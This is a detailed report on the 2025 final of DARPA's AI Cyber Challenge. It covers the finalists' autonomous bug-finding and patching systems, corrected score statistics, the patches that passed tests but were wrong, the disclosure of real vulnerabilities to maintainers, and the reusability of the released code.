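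Theori gave language models much more freedom in RoboDuck, whose agents decided which code to read and which tools to use. That freedom had limits, and Theori's *Building Effective LLM Agents* (2025) recommends breaking tasks into parts and choosing an agent's tools carefully. Buttercup's designers would probably agree with that advice. Theori (2025) describes RoboDuck as the only finalist with a complete method for producing proofs without fuzzing or similar techniques, though it also ran fuzzers. RoboDuck used the same candidate list to guide its search, write patches and judge the organizers' reports.

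FuzzingBrain, built by one of the smallest teams, had 23 strategies, 10 for proofs and 13 for patches, which it ran in parallel on about 100 virtual machines. Each strategy was a short Python program that could fail without affecting the others. AI tools wrote more than 90% of the system's code. The design depended on making many attempts, which is expensive and produces many wrong answers. The team also had to build its own code-analysis tools for C and Java after repeated problems with speed and accuracy.

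Artiphishell had the widest range of techniques, with 53 components that a custom platform started when they were needed. It kept all the patches its two patchers produced, waited at least an hour, and then submitted them, starting with those that stopped the most proofs. Waiting lost it points but gave it time to find a more complete repair. Its many components also created more ways to fail. After the final, Shellphish reported several faults, including a wrong setting for the system's model budget.

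Atlantis used almost as many techniques but divided them among separate systems for C, for Java and for any language. Team Atlanta had different groups build these systems and make opposite choices on purpose. The C system made extensive changes to programs during compilation, which gives the fuzzer more information but can break the build, while the system for any language made none. The team planned to spend about three quarters of its model budget on finding flaws and a quarter on patching (Kim, Han and colleagues, *ATLANTIS*, 2025). Atlantis was also the only finalist to run a language model that its own team had trained further, which it used to find the code a patching agent needs to see.

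Atlantis used eight agents for patching, six built by its team and two existing open-source ones. It ran the most reliable agents first, because the fastest ones tended to produce bad patches, such as ones that deleted the function that crashed. In a later test, Kim, Min and colleagues gave five of the team's agents 92 proofs from the contest's challenges and ran each agent five times. The two best agents each produced passing patches for 84 flaws, and all five together covered 87, only three more. Running several agents helped more during the final, when one failed because a code-search tool wouldn't start and another hit a limit on model requests, but the rest kept producing patches.

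## What the 2025 final showed, and what its scores hide

The seven systems in DARPA's final together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). These totals include any flaw that at least one system found or patched, so each system did considerably worse alone. The proofs that Team Atlanta recovered from its winning system, Atlantis, covered 33 planted flaws. Trail of Bits reports that Buttercup, the runner-up, found 28 vulnerabilities and patched 19, though the 28 may include a flaw that nobody planted. Buttercup found at most 44% of the planted flaws and patched at most 30%. These rates are a better guide than the combined totals to what a maintainer could expect from installing one system.

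### Corrected percentages

Some sources give lower percentages because they use an earlier count of the planted flaws. In *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, Carney said on the award stage that the systems had found 54 of 70 flaws (77%) and patched 43 (61%). CyberScoop's *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery and patching* repeated both figures. The organizers then recounted and found that the final had contained only 63 planted flaws, so the percentages rose although the systems' results had not changed. Virtualization Review (2025) still reported 70 flaws that September.

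DARPA corrected the total on its page but left another mistake there. It writes that teams "patched 68% of the vulnerabilities identified," up from 25% in the semifinal. The 43 flaws that teams patched were 68% of all the planted flaws and 80% of those the systems found.

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
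| Patched, as a share of those found | 68% | 80% |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |

Most of the systems' improvement came from finding more flaws. DARPA's wording suggests that they became almost three times as good at repairing the flaws they found, but they had already patched 68% of the flaws they found in 2024.

### Two different tests

The two rounds also differed too much for the table to show how far the systems improved in a year. They used different flaws, mostly in different projects, and only the semifinal included the Linux kernel. The 2024 totals combine results from nearly 40 systems, compared with only seven in 2025, and that difference alone should have favored the semifinal.

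Most of the other changes since the 2024 semifinal favored the teams in the final. In 2024 the systems ran in a tightly restricted environment that the organizers controlled, and a system got no credit for patching a flaw it hadn't found itself. In 2025 the teams ran their systems on their own cloud machines, after three practice rounds. lkmidas (2025), of the finalist team 42-b3yond-6ug, writes that neither the team's system nor the contest's infrastructure was mature at the semifinal. The commercial models had also improved. Carney's slides list Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-4.1, all released in 2025, among the models the finalists used most.

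The organizers also deliberately made some of the final's flaws easy to find. *Littoral Bonsai*, AIxCC's note on the challenge built from systemd, describes the four flaws planted there as "trivially fuzzable." At least eight harnesses could trigger one of them. The organizers wanted to test whether a system could tell the four apart and repair the right mistake, and they used five overflows in Shadowsocks for the same purpose. These nine flaws make up 14% of the total, and they raise the discovery rate, but finding them is weak evidence of how well the systems search.

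A fair comparison would require running the 2025 systems on the 2024 challenges. Neither DARPA nor Zhang and colleagues, who had access to the organizers' data, report doing this.

The finalists appear to have patched a larger share of the flaws in C than in Java, judging by the details that Zhang and colleagues give. This casts doubt on DARPA's claim that the systems, which did best on C programs in the semifinal, had similar success in both languages in the final. No system patched any of the seven flaws in Apache POI, a Java library for Office documents, although several systems found them. Four of the nine flaws in PDFBox also went unpatched because no system triggered them. The finalists therefore patched at most 12 of the 23 Java flaws, or 52%. To reach their total of 43 patched flaws, they must have patched at least 31 of the 40 in C, or 78%.

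### The scoreboard

The points below come from Carney's slides. The penalty is the points each team lost through the accuracy multiplier, and the last column shows how many of its patches the contest accepted, excluding duplicates.

| Team | Proofs | Patches | Judging reports | Bundles | Penalty | Final score | Patches accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.7 | 171.1 | 6.0 | 136.4 | −0.4 | 392.8 | 31 of 37 |
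| Trail of Bits | 52.5 | 101.2 | 1.0 | 65.3 | −0.6 | 219.4 | 19 of 24 |
| Theori | 58.1 | 110.3 | 5.0 | 53.6 | −16.3 | 210.7 | 20 of 63 |
| All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain | 54.8 | 77.6 | 6.5 | 28.3 | −13.5 | 153.7 | 14 of 60 |
| Shellphish | 47.9 | 54.3 | 8.5 | 25.3 | −0.1 | 135.9 | 11 of 11 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.4 | 14.2 | 9.8 | 11.0 | −0.3 | 105.0 | 3 of 4 |
| Lacrosse | 1.7 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 3.6 | −1.1 | 9.6 | 1 of 3 |

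Team Atlanta scored almost 80% more than Trail of Bits. The largest part of its 173-point lead, 71 points, came from bundles, which mostly give teams extra points for proofs and patches that have already scored. Another 70 points came from the patches themselves. Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, was clearly the best in the final, but its percentage lead was somewhat larger in points than in number of patches.

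The scores are a poor guide to what each system could do. BugBuster, 42-b3yond-6ug's system, earned the second-most points for proofs but only 14 for patches. According to the team's own analysis, it missed most of the patch points because of a bug in the part that submitted patches.

### Crashes and full disks

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gaps between the teams to stability, meaning whether a system kept working. The organizers released the challenges in seven batches over the six days. Atlantis scored in all seven. Buttercup was competitive early but earned little after the third batch, and Theori's RoboDuck faded after the fourth. Lacrosse almost stopped scoring after the early batches, when its only scheduler ran out of memory. Before that, it had produced more than 1,200 proofs, all for the same flaw.

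The most likely cause of the trouble at Trail of Bits and Theori is a Wireshark challenge in the third batch, whose compiled programs were so large that they could fill a disk. RoboDuck also seems to have failed to clean up after finished work, because according to its records it was still sending model requests about projects from the first batch during the third. Zhang and colleagues offer these explanations as hypotheses. Each system ran on many machines at once, and the teams chose which records to send to the organizers.

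Even the winning system, Atlantis, had a serious failure. It showed as running throughout the Apache POI challenges but produced nothing for them. Those challenges contained seven of the 63 planted flaws.

Trail of Bits had already seen a small fault stop its whole system. In the second practice round, Buttercup broke down after three of 18 challenges because of a problem with the length of a filename. Trail of Bits explains in its DEF CON talk that Buttercup succeeded on all 18 when the team later repeated the round. A similar fault in the scored round could have cost the company $3 million.

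The breakdowns are less discouraging than they look for someone who wants to use these systems, because an engineer can restart a crashed scheduler or buy a larger disk. The contest banned both, so the scores mostly rank the teams by how well their software ran unattended for six days rather than by whose methods find and repair the most flaws.

### The penalty that cost Theori second place

Before the accuracy penalty, Theori had 227.0 points and Trail of Bits had 220.0. The penalty took 16.3 points from Theori and 0.6 from Trail of Bits, which put Theori 8.7 points behind. The difference in prize money between second and third place was $1.5 million.

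The contest rejected 43 of Theori's 63 counted patches and 46 of the 60 from All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain. Most of the rejected patches came in bursts on a few challenges, so neither system was equally unreliable on every challenge. Zhang and colleagues suspect the bursts came from features such as writing many patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates.

The penalty was mild, though decisive. Theori lost about 7% of its points after more than two thirds of its patches failed, and it still won $1.5 million. The seven teams submitted a total of 202 counted patches, and the contest accepted 99.

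### What ordinary tools could do

Zhang and colleagues also measured how many of the planted flaws simpler methods could find and repair. The ordinary fuzzer triggered 34 of the 63. For repairs, they used two general-purpose agents: Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial programming agent, and a minimal patching agent that is also one of the eight in Atlantis. Both worked from the crash reports, so neither had to find the flaws. The researchers ran each agent three times, combined the results and read the patches by hand. The minimal agent correctly repaired 31 flaws and Claude Code 33, for a total of 36 different flaws between them.

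| | Finding flaws | Repairing flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Finalists and the simpler methods | 32 | 27 |
| Only the finalists | 22 | 16 |
| Only the simpler methods | 2 | 9 |
| Neither | 7 | 11 |
| Planted flaws | 63 | 63 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system applying these simple methods reliably would have finished in the top three. This is believable, since Buttercup came second with 28 flaws found and 19 patched. But the fuzzer and the agents had much easier conditions. They worked on one task at a time, without sharing machines with other challenges, and didn't have to group crashes, choose which patches to submit or keep running for six days. A team that built a system around them would have faced the engineering problems that stopped several finalists.

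The simpler methods repaired nine flaws that no other method did. This probably reflects the conditions the patching agents ran under more than their ability, because most finalists used comparable agents. In some cases, the system never produced the proof its patching agent was waiting for. In others, too many crashes arrived at once.

The agents did well on textbook mistakes. They added missing length and null checks, turned off unsafe settings in XML readers and deleted the labeled backdoors. They did badly when the crash happened far from the mistake or when the repair depended on code in several files. The 16 flaws that only the finalists repaired include several of these harder cases, so the two years of work produced some repair ability that a general agent lacked at the time of the experiment.

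### Patches that pass every test and are still wrong

Claude Code produced patches that passed every automatic test for 53 of the flaws, and the minimal agent did so for 57. By that count alone, each agent would have repaired more flaws than all seven finalists combined. But when Zhang and colleagues read the patches, they found that 20 of Claude Code's 53 (38%) and 26 of the minimal agent's 57 (46%) were wrong.

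One of the wrong patches was for a path traversal flaw in the archive library Commons Compress. An archive can contain symbolic links, small files that only point to another file. An attacker can add a link that points outside the folder where the user is unpacking the archive, then use it to read or overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. The correct patch checks where each link leads and refuses any that lead outside the folder.

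The agent's patch stopped the attack, but it also rewrote harmless links. It changed relative links, which locate a file from the link's own position (such as "the file next to this one"), into absolute links, which give the full location on that computer. The unpacked files work at first, but if the user later moves the folder, the links still point to the old location and break. The project's tests didn't cover this, so the patch passed.

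Other patches failed in ways that a user might never connect with a security update. One for libavif, an image library, stopped the crash but produced the wrong colors along the edges of pictures. Some Wireshark patches relied on the length stated in a network packet, which an attacker can set to anything, instead of the length the program had already verified. A programmer who knew the project would probably have noticed the mistake.

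The finalists' error rates and the agents' measure different things, although Zhang and colleagues treat the finalists' as lower. The agents' rates, 38% and 46%, count patches that passed the automatic tests and then failed when a person read them. The finalists' rates, 16% for Team Atlanta and 21% for Trail of Bits, count patches that the contest rejected. Its scoring relied mainly on automatic tests, though these included proofs from all seven teams, so a patch that broke relative links could have counted as correct. The finalists' true error rates may therefore be higher, and some of the 43 repaired flaws may have bad repairs.

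Shellphish had all 11 of its counted patches accepted. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to its strict filtering and partly to the particular challenges it happened to patch. Eleven patches are too few to show that the filtering solves the problem.

Bad patches also caused most of the bundle errors. The teams submitted 99 bundles and got 91 right. Seven of the eight failures happened because the patch didn't work, and one because the system had linked the wrong items. In its DEF CON slides, o2lab lists better patch validation among the field's next tasks, because existing checks cover only the proof and the program's functions.

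### Finalists studying their own contest

The study by Zhang and colleagues is the most detailed account of the final, and nearly everything above about causes depends on it. It appeared at USENIX Security, a leading academic conference, in August 2026. Its 21 authors include ten from Team Atlanta, three from All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain and two from Lacrosse. The other six work for Kudu Dynamics, the company that ran the contest for DARPA. ARPA-H funded the research, and Team Atlanta contributed a gift.

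So people with a stake in the contest wrote all of it, and one of its main conclusions favors them, because if crashes explain the scores, the finalists' ideas were sound and only the engineering failed. Most of the praise for Atlantis as the best balance of technique and reliability also comes from the people who built it. But the same researchers published the experiment with ordinary tools, which makes the contest look easier, and reported failures in their own systems. The scores match the ones Carney had shown a year earlier, so they don't depend on the researchers' judgment.

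The experiments might have triggered more than 34 flaws with a longer run, a different fuzzer, or the collections of starting inputs that some teams had prepared privately. The researchers did not test each part of the finalists' systems separately because they judged that it would cost too much, so their explanations of which techniques mattered are informed interpretations of the results.

### Easy to see, hard to prove

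Stenberg, curl's maintainer, thought the flaws planted in his project were too easy to find. He writes on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that the organizers added three invented communication protocols to curl, one of them called "totallyfineprotocl," each with a crude null-pointer mistake. Such a mistake crashes the program when it tries to use a memory address set to zero. He suspected that many current tools would find these flaws, though he hadn't looked closely at the other projects.

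Yet two of these three mistakes appear, from their descriptions, to be the curl flaws behind encryption and bit operations that neither the fuzzer nor any finalist could trigger. A programmer reading the code sees these mistakes at once, but a system earned nothing for them without a working input. The contest therefore counted some flaws as missed that a tool could have pointed out in a sentence. That might have satisfied a maintainer, but the organizers had good reason not to reward unproven claims, since doing so would also have rewarded false alarms.

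Results were weak in the only part of the final that tested judgment without proof. Of the 13 static-analysis reports, BugBuster judged 10 correctly and Shellphish's system nine. A program that always answered "true" would have got eight right. The final had too few of these reports to show that language models are good at sorting real warnings from false ones, which takes up much of a security team's day.

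The final showed that software can find and repair a flaw in a large, unfamiliar program without human supervision, usually within an hour or so. The 22 flaws that ordinary fuzzing missed and the 16 that the general agents failed to repair are the best evidence that the finalists added something. The systems also found a number of real bugs, but the other flaws existed only in DARPA's copies of the software. No maintainer had to decide whether to trust one of the patches or work out why it was wrong.

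## From a real bug found to a fix in the project

The finalists also found flaws that nobody had planted, in software used outside the contest. Those findings could protect users only after several people had checked and accepted them and repaired the code.

Many findings stall before a fix reaches the project, but one that the team All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain made after the contest went smoothly. The team's fuzzer made `convert_utf16_to_utf8_safe`, a function in the simdutf library, read past the end of its memory. simdutf converts text between Unicode formats, and the JavaScript platforms Node.js and Bun depend on it. The team reported the flaw, and the maintainers promptly merged a fix and shipped it in version 7.7.2, according to FuzzingBrain.

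### Where findings drop out

Someone first has to reproduce the crash in the project's current code. This can fail because the code has changed or because the crash happens only sometimes. The crash may also come from the harness, which calls the library's functions directly and can pass them values that no real program would. Before reporting a crash, the FuzzingBrain team therefore checks that the harness has sound logic, calls the function correctly, enters the code at the right point, and doesn't artificially cross a security boundary. The team says fewer than 5% of its findings are false positives.

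The crash then has to matter to the project. A threat model is a project's account of which attacks it tries to withstand. Apache POI, which reads Office documents, warns programmers that processing a file may cause any kind of exception, which is an error that interrupts the program. Woeste explains that POI therefore doesn't consider an exception alone to be a security bug. DARPA's scoring applied one definition of a crash to every project, whatever its threat model.

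Such rules can go out of date. A mailing-list post published by Openwall (2026), a security project, argues that people can now often turn a crash once dismissed as "reachable, but no known exploit" into a working attack quickly and with little effort. The writer doesn't want a security advisory for every minor crash, but thinks projects should revisit rules that assume attacks take a lot of work to develop. POI's rule would probably still hold, because it makes the calling program responsible for catching errors, however hard an attack is to develop.

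If the bug does count, the finder normally tells the maintainers privately so that attackers don't learn of it before a fix exists. Zhang and colleagues describe a standard procedure for the real flaws from DARPA's final. The coordinators sent each project the proof and advice on a fix, by email or through its security mailing list, and kept the details secret until a fix was out or 90 days had passed. A finding can stall here if nobody has time for it. FuzzingBrain had reported five flaws in BlueZ, the Bluetooth software used on Linux, and all five were still waiting for a fix in February 2026.

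Next, the maintainers review the patch, if there is one. They may reject it, rewrite it, or ignore it and write their own, so a count of fixed bugs doesn't show how many of a system's patches they used. The project then has to release the new version, and other software has to adopt it. The Openwall post describes this problem for Rust, where programs are built from packages called crates that depend on other crates. A fix to a crate three levels down doesn't reach a program's users until every crate in between publishes an update and the program switches to it.

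### Eighteen, 25 or 27

Three different counts of the real flaws found in the final are in circulation.

| Count | Reported by | What it covers | Patches written by the systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | DARPA, August 2025 | Real vulnerabilities, 6 in C and 12 in Java | 11 |
| 25 | Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Distinct vulnerabilities in ten projects | 12 |
| 27 | Woeste | Issues that engineers reproduced before disclosure | No total given |

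Woeste works for the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), which the Open Source Security Foundation brought in to handle the disclosures. OSTIF chose Ada Logics, a company that specializes in fuzzing open-source software, to test each finding before anyone sent it to a maintainer.

None of these sources explains how its count relates to the others, but timing and method may explain the differences. DARPA announced its 18 about five weeks after the scored round ended, when its count of planted flaws was also still wrong. Zhang and colleagues had more time and the complete competition database. Ada Logics reached 27 after several rounds of testing and discussions with the teams, and it counted issues to report. Two crashes with one underlying cause can easily be counted as two issues, especially because researchers disagree about when two flaws are the same.

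The lists of projects don't match either. Woeste names six: curl, shadowsocks-libev, Healthcare Data Harmonization, HertzBeat, Little CMS and Mongoose. She leaves out Apache POI, although she uses it as her example of a project whose threat model excluded some findings. Her list may therefore cover only projects that still had findings to report, which would explain why Zhang and colleagues have four more.

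It is also unclear whether Ada Logics discarded any findings to arrive at 27. Woeste first describes the 27 as the issues the engineers could confirm from a list of potential bugs, but later writes that there were 27 candidates and the engineers reproduced them all. If the original list was longer, the engineers failed to reproduce some findings, and a 100% success rate would be misleading.

The patch counts refer to patches the competing systems wrote, whether or not a project accepted them. All 11 patches in DARPA's count were for Java programs, and the systems wrote three of them without a proof, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. They wrote none for the six flaws in C. If the 25 vulnerabilities include DARPA's 18, the other seven added only one patch to the count. Many of the patches may have been poor, like most of those Atlantis wrote for unplanted flaws.

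Adding up the teams' own claims would give a fourth, inflated count. FuzzingBrain says it found 28 vulnerabilities "in real-world projects" in the final, but only six were real flaws, and other teams also found four of those.

### What became of the 27

Some of the 27 fell outside a project's threat model, and the projects had already fixed others, but Woeste doesn't say how many. The bug that OSS-Fuzz had found first was still unfixed. DARPA also reported that maintainers found and patched one of the six C flaws at about the same time as the competitors.

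Some of the early fixes may have been an indirect result of the contest. According to Woeste, the teams gave fuzzing harnesses to the projects before Ada Logics had finished its checks, and the projects probably used them to find the same bugs. If so, the contest helped remove flaws that can't be credited to its official reports. This makes it harder to say how many bugs were repaired because of the autonomous systems.

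Woeste writes that the systems' findings led to fixes and that the engineers sent system-written patches with several of the reports, but she gives no total of merged fixes. Zhang and colleagues say that the coordinators had reported every real vulnerability, but that disclosure was still under way when the study was published in 2026. The study omits details of the flaws so that attackers cannot use them. The number of real vulnerabilities fixed through the contest is therefore somewhere between a few and 27, and nobody outside the disclosure process can check it.

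Communication with maintainers was patchy in at least one case. In October 2025, two months after the final, curl's lead maintainer, Stenberg, wrote on daniel.haxx.se that he was still waiting for details of some teams' scans of curl, one of the projects with a real finding. He was also apparently trying to work out from a public web page why a curl challenge was listed with "0 vulnerabilities". He wondered whether nobody had solved it, the website had an error or it was a trick question. The likely explanation is that it was one of eight challenges that, according to Zhang and colleagues, contained no planted flaws and existed only so that the systems could look for real ones.

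Woeste concludes from the rejected findings that a system could read a project's documentation and compare each crash with the kinds of bugs the project accepts before reporting anything. A language model would be well suited to this because threat models are written in ordinary prose. The approach would help less with the many projects that have no written threat model.

### $10,000 a bug

The $1.4 million that DARPA and ARPA-H added after the final was meant for building the systems into real infrastructure software, which for ARPA-H included hospital systems. Carney told reporters that the teams would receive the money in stages as they demonstrated measurable adoption by important infrastructure organizations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. The news site Axios also reported that DARPA would release it in stages.

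The teams seem to have earned the money differently. Cybersecurity Dive describes it as a reward for finalists who used their own systems to find and fix vulnerabilities in important software. DARPA reviewed which projects the teams proposed to examine, then tracked how they dealt with the maintainers. When the program ended in March 2026, DARPA had awarded $830,000 and the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 open-source and commercial projects, including Android, Linux, the database SQLite and the data store Redis.

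Cybersecurity Dive reports that each team could earn up to $200,000, with a maximum of $10,000 per project. The team limit is consistent with the $1.4 million total, since there were seven teams. The project limit is consistent with the $830,000 only if several teams could collect for the same project, because a single $10,000 award for each of the 30-odd projects would come to well under half that amount. Reaching $830,000 would take at least 83 awards. The teams found exactly 83 vulnerabilities, so DARPA most likely paid $10,000 for each one, but its announcement of the bonus doesn't give a payment rule that would settle the question.

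On that reading, the teams could have earned money for 140 vulnerabilities and fell 57 short, leaving $570,000 unspent. Some teams may have reached their limit while others hardly took part, and DARPA may not have accepted every finding, so the shortfall doesn't necessarily mean that the teams had trouble finding bugs.

Paying for bugs has two advantages over paying for adoption. Maintainers can confirm that a vulnerability is real, while a hospital may count as having adopted a tool just by agreeing to try it. Fixing bugs also helps users directly. But a team can earn the whole bonus by running its own software, so the $830,000 is not evidence that anyone else was using these systems. Cybersecurity Dive doesn't report how many of the 83 flaws the projects had fixed or how serious the flaws were.

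### What the teams have found since

Several teams report their own totals, which overlap with the paid findings to an unknown extent. FuzzingBrain, Team Atlanta and 42-b3yond-6ug together claim 109 vulnerabilities, more than DARPA counted for all seven teams, so their totals must include some findings outside the bonus program.

| Team | Found | Confirmed by maintainers | Fixed | Who reports it |
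|---|---|---|---|---|
| All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain | 62 in 26 projects | 43 (69%) | 36 (58%) | The team, to February 2026 |
| Team Atlanta | 25 in 16 projects | 17 (68%) | 9 (36%) | Woeste |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 22, of which 12 are kernel-related | Not given | Not given | Woeste |
| Trail of Bits | 2,036 reports on 70 codebases | Not given separately | 466 (23%) | The company |
| Theori | No total given | Not given | Not given | Cybersecurity Dive |

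Of Team Atlanta's 17 confirmed flaws, nine had been fixed and fixes for the other eight were in progress. None of these sources gives a comparable count for Shellphish or Lacrosse.

FuzzingBrain's record is the easiest to check. The team names the project for at least 33 of its 36 fixes and often gives the number of the public report or code change. It rates four of its findings as critical, 18 as high severity, 32 as medium and three as low, leaving five unrated. These are the team's own ratings, and a maintainer might rate the same bug lower.

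OpenPrinting CUPS, the printing software used on Linux and other systems, fixed all six bugs that the team reported, though they were not equally serious. One was a heap buffer overflow, and another let an attacker choose where users were sent during login. A third, listed as "API misuse in fuzz_ppd_gen_conflicts," appears from its name to be a mistake in a fuzzing harness, which ordinary users never run. Fixing it makes future testing more reliable but doesn't remove anything an attacker could exploit.

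The type of project seems to affect the outcome as much as the type of bug does. Apache Avro, a data format used in many large data systems, fixed three of the team's findings within days. Its Java code had accepted negative sizes for blocks and text, and a small compressed file could expand to fill the computer's memory. OpenH264, a video library, had confirmed a flaw but had not released a fix. FuzzingBrain attributes such differences partly to whether a project has an active security team, and says that the fastest fixes follow a clear report with a minimal proof and a proposed patch. The lack of a fix may therefore be weak evidence that a finding was poor.

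The kernel results from 42-b3yond-6ug are harder to assess. Carney told Cybersecurity Dive that the team's findings could have let attackers disable devices common in critical infrastructure. In February 2026, the Open Source Security Foundation's podcast, *What's in the SOSS?*, reported that Linux developers had accepted some of the team's patches. But much of the team's work dealt with "out-of-tree" code, which is maintained separately from the main kernel, so a flaw there affects only systems that include that code. Woeste also credits the team with finding ten vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, including OpenLDAP, where FuzzingBrain also found two.

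Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that its system, now called Xint, had found flaws in Redis, Postgres, MariaDB, Python, Linux and the kernel of Apple's operating systems. The company did not say how many of these flaws had been confirmed or fixed.

The largest total, 2,036 reports from Trail of Bits, needs the most careful reading. The company counts 466 reports with a merged fix, 213 with a fix waiting for the project's decision and 1,357 labeled "reported + confirmed." Because the three groups add up to the total, the last one must hold every report not in the other two, presumably including some that no maintainer has confirmed. The total also includes reports closed during triage, the sorting of valid reports from invalid ones. Two entries appear to describe the same flaw, in which a message from a control protocol called IEC-104 makes a network tool stop recording.

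These results also aren't evidence of what Buttercup, Trail of Bits' contest system, can do. Buttercup may have contributed, but none of the listed bugs are credited to it. Many of the entries have labels beginning with "PTP," which probably stands for Patch the Planet, the company's project that uses OpenAI's models and human reviewers.

### The people who read the reports

Maintainers were complaining about AI-written bug reports well before they received the final's results. curl stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports at the end of January 2026, which Stenberg blamed on the large number of poor submissions, many written with AI. In late 2025, developers of the video software FFmpeg complained instead that Google was using AI to find real bugs in their code but leaving volunteers to write the fixes.

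The finalists' systems were designed to avoid both problems by supplying a proof and usually a patch. The proof largely deals with the complaint from curl, because it includes an input that others can run to check that the program crashes, rather than just a convincing description that a language model could have invented. Without such proofs, the security company ZeroPath sent Stenberg more than 600 potential issues in curl, and he found that some were right and others less so. But a proof shows only that the program crashes, so a maintainer may still have to explain why the crash isn't a security problem, as with the POI findings.

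A patch is a weaker answer to FFmpeg's complaint. A correct or nearly correct patch can save a maintainer time, because reviewing a small repair is usually quicker than writing one. But the maintainer still has to understand the flaw to judge the repair, and a patch that hides the crash without fixing the underlying mistake can take up more time than a bug report with no patch. The project also has to maintain the new code after the submitter has moved on.

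Jeff Diecks, who manages the Open Source Security Foundation's work on the contest, said on the foundation's podcast that some projects thought it too aggressive for a stranger to start by submitting a patch straight to their review queue. The teams' discussion group suggested first opening an issue that explains what the system found and how, then attaching the patch. This takes the sender a few minutes and lets maintainers reject a finding before reading any code.

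Submitting reports more considerately doesn't reduce their number, though. The FuzzingBrain team submitted more than 40 vulnerabilities in January 2026 alone. Trail of Bits' list has more than a hundred entries for Scapy, a tool for creating and examining network traffic, nearly all with a proposed fix. Even if every fix is correct, somebody has to read the reports. A large company could assign an engineer to read them for a month, but a volunteer would have to give up evenings or leave them unread.

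Diecks reports that the CUPS maintainers were pleased and thanked the FuzzingBrain team for its bug reports, patches, and new harnesses, which let more of the program be fuzzed. Harnesses may be the most welcome contribution, because a project can keep using them to find bugs without depending on the team that wrote them. Diecks's account is second-hand and comes from an organization that promotes the systems. Woeste says that OSTIF asked the affected projects about their experience, but she doesn't publish their answers, so Stenberg's blog post remains the most detailed account by a maintainer.

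The good reception also depended on human review. Ada Logics reproduced each of the final's findings by hand, and OSTIF describes its own role as sparing maintainers that work. The systems' proofs and patches made the work easier, but neither group trusted the systems to contact a project unsupervised. A maintainer who ran one of these systems without such help would have to sort its findings alone.

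## From released code to tools that others run

That maintainer would first have to get the system running, which for most of the seven was a large engineering job. AIxCC presents the seven releases on its archive site as a way to speed up the technology's spread and use. But more than half a year after the final, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) reviewed all seven codebases in *OSS-CRS* and concluded that the systems were "largely unusable outside their original teams." Most of them had worked on Atlantis, and they counted it among the hardest to reuse.

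### Code written for a cloud that no longer exists

In the final, each team ran its system on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The organizers shut that environment down afterward, but the published code still depends on it. Atlantis needs more than 20 virtual machines and 42 TiB of storage, and it sends Azure commands to add or remove machines while running, so copying the code to another computer isn't enough to make it work. AIxCC has also published the contest's infrastructure, so an engineer could in principle rebuild the original environment, but somebody would have to pay for the machines.

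Chin and colleagues also found that the seven teams had each built much of the same infrastructure. Every system needed software to start its machines, pass messages between components, track spending on language models, and rebuild a program to test a patch. The teams chose different products for these jobs and wrote their own code to connect them. Five used LiteLLM as their gateway for model requests, but each still wrote its own budget controls. The systems take a lot of work to maintain, because each team has to repair its own whenever an AI company changes its interface or withdraws a model. One part of Atlantis requires nine specific models, all from 2024 or 2025.

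Researchers also couldn't take a component out of any of the systems and use it elsewhere. To combine the fuzzer from Atlantis with the patching agents from Buttercup, for example, they would have had to rewrite one inside the other. The contest had scored only whole systems, so it was hard to tell which techniques worked best.

The teams had little reason to avoid any of this. They wrote their systems for the machines DARPA would use for scoring, and they earned no points for making them run anywhere else.

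### Versions for a single machine

The review itself suggests that "largely unusable" is too strong for some of the seven systems. Three teams released a standalone version after the contest, and Shellphish published a guide to running Artiphishell locally. The table also gives the number of container images (packages containing a program and everything it needs to run) in each system.

| System | Container images | Version for one machine | What happened next |
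|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 9 or more | None | Team Atlanta moved its bug-finding parts to a new framework, OSS-CRS |
| Buttercup | 14 or more | Yes | Trail of Bits kept it free and built a separate system for medical devices |
| RoboDuck | 1 | Yes | Theori archived the contest code and sells a product called Xint |
| FuzzingBrain | 4 | Yes | The Open Source Security Foundation hosts it |
| Artiphishell | 53 | Guide only | Bug-finding parts added to OSS-CRS |
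| BugBuster | 16 | None | Bug-finding parts added to OSS-CRS |
| Lacrosse | 3 or more | None | Bug-finding parts added to OSS-CRS |

Buttercup looks like the easiest to try. According to Trail of Bits' *Buttercup is now open-source!* (2025), the standalone version runs on a typical laptop and keeps AI spending within a single project's budget. Help Net Security's *Buttercup* lists a minimum of eight processor cores, 16 GB of memory and 100 GB of free disk space. A large project such as Wireshark can need much more disk space. The user also pays OpenAI, Anthropic or Google for the models, up to a limit set in the program.

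A standalone version also needs someone to maintain it. In *OSS-CRS*, a slide presentation from May 2026, Chin described the seven releases as "largely unmaintained." Two were archived, three showed no activity and two were active. FuzzingBrain is probably one of the active two, since its team was still using it in early 2026. Theori archived its repository on February 6, 2026, so the code can still be copied but not updated there. Theori had always called it a snapshot of what ran in the final, and an archive is fine for that purpose, but it's a poor starting point for a maintainer who needs the program to work next year.

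### How OSS-CRS runs other teams' systems

Chin and colleagues built OSS-CRS, a free framework for running cyber reasoning systems, to deal with these problems. The framework doesn't look for flaws itself. It accepts any project that already has OSS-Fuzz build files and at least one harness. The user writes one configuration file, which names the systems to run and the resources each may use, and then runs three commands.

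1. *Prepare* builds the containers that hold each system's tools. They contain nothing specific to the target, so the user can keep them for other projects.
2. *Build* compiles the target in every variant the chosen systems need, such as one that detects memory errors and one that records which code has run. It can also save a snapshot of the compiled program for testing patches later.
3. *Run* starts all the systems at once and continues until a time limit or until the user stops it. The results are proofs of vulnerability and patches.

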